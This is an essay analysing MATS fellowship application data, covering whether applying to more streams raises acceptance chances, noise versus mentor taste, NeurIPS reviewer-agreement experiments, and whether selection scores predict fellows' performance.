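The best data on whether extra applications help come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's application records, dated 10 May 2026. It is on a generic web host rather than MATS's own site, and MATS doesn't seem to have published or endorsed it. The author probably worked for or with MATS, since they had internal records for five cohorts and recommended changes for Autumn 2026. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refers to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that an AI did part of the work.

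The cohort size in the analysis matches the one that MATS announced, and the offer rate fits the range on MATS's advice page.

The written conclusions are less reliable than the tables. For example, one conclusion is that applicants in the lowest few tenths of central scores at the stream stage almost never appeared on a stream's list. But in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, streams ranked 19% of the bottom tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth, perhaps because some low scorers had come in by special routes.

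### Do more streams help?

MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream in Summer 2026. The table below compares the results with two simple models. In the first, every stream has the same independent 5.2% chance of ranking any applicant, which reproduces the result for people who applied to three to five streams. In the second, 27% of applicants have a 26% chance of being ranked by each stream, and everyone else has no chance.

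| Streams | People | Average number | Average central score (out of 4) | Ranked | Model 1: equal chances | Model 2: two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 5.5% | 7% | 9% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 3.9 | 1.37 | 18.7% | 19% | 19% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 7.8 | 2.07 | 17.5% | 34% | 24% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 12.3 | 2.32 | 26.8% | 48% | 26% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 18.1 | 2.67 | 29.5% | 62% | 27% |
| Over 20 | 82 | 26.5 | 2.51 | 23.2% | 76% | 27% |

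If every application had the same independent chance of success, people who applied widely would have succeeded far more often than they did. This model predicts a 48% success rate at about 12 streams, compared with the actual 27%, and 62% at 18 streams, compared with 30%. Chance variation among people who applied to three to five streams can't explain the gap, because even if their true rate was only 14%, the model would still predict about 38% at 12 streams.

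One likely reason is that mentors partly agree about who is good. Applicants with higher central scores tended to appear on more streams' lists (a correlation of 0.25), so a weakness that puts off one mentor will often put off the next. People also presumably apply first to the streams that suit them best, so their twelfth application would be less likely to succeed than their third. They may also write hurried answers when filling in a dozen forms.

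The two-group model fits much better, though its numbers were chosen to fit and real applicants don't fall into two distinct groups. If it were roughly right, going from four streams to eight would raise a strong applicant's chance from 70% to 91% and wouldn't help anyone else. The overall success rate would rise by only about six percentage points. So extra applications could be useful to some people even if the average benefit is small.

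In the fitted logistic regression, the number of streams predicts appearing on a list more strongly than the central score does. The standardized coefficients are 0.28 for the number of streams and 0.19 for the score. Each is the change in the log-odds of appearing on a list when that variable rises by a standard deviation and the other stays fixed. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.32 for the number of streams and by 1.21 for the score. The author describes the effect of extra streams as small once the score is taken into account, and adds that the score has most of the influence, but the coefficients don't support the second claim.

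Calling the effect "small" may still be fair. A standard deviation is about seven streams, and multiplying the odds by 1.32 raises an average applicant's chance from 18% to 22%. If every stream offered an equal, independent chance, going from eight streams to 15 would raise it from 35% to 55%. With only 189 ranked applicants, each coefficient has a margin of error of very roughly 0.17, so it isn't clear which coefficient is larger.

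None of this is causal evidence, since applicants chose how many streams to try. The central score is also a weak control, because MATS built it for the Empirical track and about a quarter of the 1,059 people weren't on that track. For a policy researcher, the number of streams may partly reflect strengths that the score misses.

It is also unclear who belongs in the table. Elsewhere in the analysis, MATS counts only 804 people at the stream stage, with the same 189 ranked. The other 255 people in the table may have chosen streams without any mentor reading their answers. If many of them chose only one or two streams, the 5.5% for that group is too low. MATS could settle much of this by letting a random half of applicants choose up to five streams and the other half up to ten.

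A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants a five-hour engineering test, and MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* lists 80 people the stream rejected afterwards. Other streams still ranked about 23 of them, or 29%, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at the stream stage. Applying elsewhere was worthwhile for this group, but they had already passed a first cut, so they were stronger than average.

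### Which choices led to places

In Summer 2026, 66 people joined one of their top three streams, or 61% of everyone who accepted an offer, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Five of them got their third choice, and the rest got their first or second. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* puts the share in a top-three stream at 73% because it leaves out the 18 people whose stream wasn't on any list they gave.

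The matching process makes first choices look more successful than they are. If an applicant's first, sixth and ninth choices would all take them, they get one offer, normally from the first, and these figures leave out the other two successes. The 24 people who joined their fourth choice or lower are more informative, since their top three streams either didn't select them or ran out of places.

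Some applicants also ended up on a stream's list without having marked that stream as interesting in their first form, although marking streams was optional for most tracks.

### Noise or taste

Randomness in selection is a reason to apply to more streams, while differences in mentors' taste are a reason to choose streams more carefully. Suppose there are ten streams and an applicant's average chance is 10% at each. If decisions differ only by chance, it doesn't matter which streams the applicant picks. Applying to three gives a 27% chance of at least one success, and applying to all ten gives 65%.

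Now suppose two of the streams want this kind of person and would each accept them 40% of the time, while the other eight have a 2.5% chance each. The average is still 10%. An applicant who can identify those two streams and applies to them and one other has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, and applying to all ten raises it only to 71%. But an applicant who can't tell which two they are still needs to apply to most of the ten. Mentor preferences that applicants can't see therefore affect strategy in much the same way as randomness, and tailoring depends on mentors describing what they want.

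The correlations between streams' lists and the central score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, but this range doesn't show that streams differ, let alone whether they differ through taste or noise. If every stream had the same weak underlying correlation of about 0.15, lists of five to 24 people would produce roughly the spread that MATS observed. The correlations also measure only how each stream ranked people it had already decided it wanted.

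MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives better evidence of taste, because it compares the applicants that streams ranked with those the same streams turned down. Given one applicant whom interpretability streams ranked and one whom they didn't, a model using five parts of the application scores picks the ranked one 84% of the time. The figure is 75% for AI control and oversight streams and 67% for dangerous-capability streams, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each model was tested on the same people used to fit it, and each group of streams had ranked only 41 to 60 people.

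Interpretability mentors seem to have chosen fairly predictably, so a good applicant without much mathematics probably gains little from adding a fourth interpretability stream. Dangerous-capability mentors' choices were harder to predict. They may have been more random, or the mentors may have relied more on interviews and written answers that the scores don't capture.

### Two committees for the same paper

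The proper way to separate noise from taste is to give the same application to two sets of reviewers who use the same criteria. No fellowship seems to have published such a test, but NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has run one twice on research papers.

In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees independently reviewed 166 papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43, or 26% (*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, 2024). Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. But the decisions weren't purely random, because the committees would have agreed on only about 11 acceptances if their decisions had been unrelated.

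By these numbers, a paper had about a 26% chance of acceptance with one committee and a 39% chance with at least one of the two. A paper that one committee had rejected still had a 17–18% chance with the other. The second review therefore helped a good deal, but less than the simple formula predicts, since independent decisions would have raised the overall chance to 46%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about half the accepted list would change if the process were run again. NeurIPS accepted papers that either committee recommended, unless they had a fatal flaw, and this let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates two committees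 for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and finds a disagreement rate close to the 2021 figure.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that making a conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. MATS makes offers to about 6% of applicants, compared with the quarter of papers accepted in the 2014 experiment, so its decisions could be even less repeatable. But fellowships can use interviews and work tests, which may make their reviewers more consistent than paper reviewers, and MATS mentors deliberately use different criteria.

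The comparison applies better to separate fellowships than to MATS streams. Each fellowship evaluates the whole application afresh, as a second committee does, while MATS streams share a central review.

### Does selection predict performance?

According to the MATS analysis, application features explained less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. But MATS's figures for the three cohorts were 8%, 34% and 26%, so the claim holds only for the first, 7.0.

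Even these figures probably overstate real predictive power. The later two regressions used about seven to nine features on only 67 and 55 fellows, and that many features with no predictive value would explain 11–17% of the variation by chance. Chance could account for nearly all of the 8% in cohort 7.0.

A second problem has the opposite effect. Only fellows have ratings, and they resemble each other more than applicants do. Suppose application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance across the whole pool, and so explain 25% of the variation. If MATS admitted the top 5.7% by score, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.21, and the scores would explain only 4% of the variation. A low figure for fellows is therefore consistent with quite good selection from the full pool.

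The same problem affects the coding test. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a successful applicant had a higher coding score than an unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. Fellows who got in despite poor coding scores probably had other strengths that impressed MATS, and those strengths could hide any benefit of coding ability. The paper still makes a reasonable case for giving the test less weight, since three cohorts show no sign that it helps to choose between good candidates. MATS kept a coding assessment for Empirical applicants in Winter 2027.

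*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that a Yale student group's interview scores didn't predict how engaged its fellows became, but the group could likewise check this only for people it had admitted. In one later round, it admitted everyone it interviewed, which allows a fairer test.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared them with reviewers' grades for the research plans that fellows wrote during the program, and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The ratings and grades may measure different things, or one or both may be noisy. If the ratings are noisy, no selection method could predict them very well.

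### Applying again, and getting past the central score

People who had applied to MATS before did much better than first-timers in Summer 2026. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 86 of 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of 1,633 first-timers (6.2%). Among Empirical applicants at the stream stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

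The author thinks the gap mostly comes from the earlier stages and narrows substantially by the time streams decide. It narrows in relative terms, from about 2.4 times the first-timers' rate to 1.8 times, but widens slightly in percentage points, from nine to 11. The two groups had almost the same average central score at that stage (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors must have liked something about the returning applicants that the score didn't measure. They may have done more research since their first attempt, or learned which streams suited them.

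Reapplying may not be what helped, since people who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again. But a rejection doesn't rule someone out. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* is by someone who applied for OpenAI internships in 2017 and 2018, didn't get an interview either time, and later worked at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

Some applicants also reached the streams in Summer 2026 despite failing the central review. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 whom MATS let through because their coding scores were in the top 10%, and streams ranked five of them. Another 118 got extra consideration because a language model had recommended them for particular streams other than Nanda's, and streams ranked 13 of them. So the central score excludes some people whom mentors would want, and an applicant rejected at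 that stage has good reason to try another fellowship.

Nanda's trainees are a more ambiguous case. Of the 23 in the regular MATS process, 13 ended up ranked. These were five of the nine who had passed the central review and eight of the 14 who had failed it, which are nearly identical success rates. Nanda's judgment and the central score evidently differ. But the eight may have been ranked through Nanda's own process, in which case they don't show that any other mentor disagreed with the central review.
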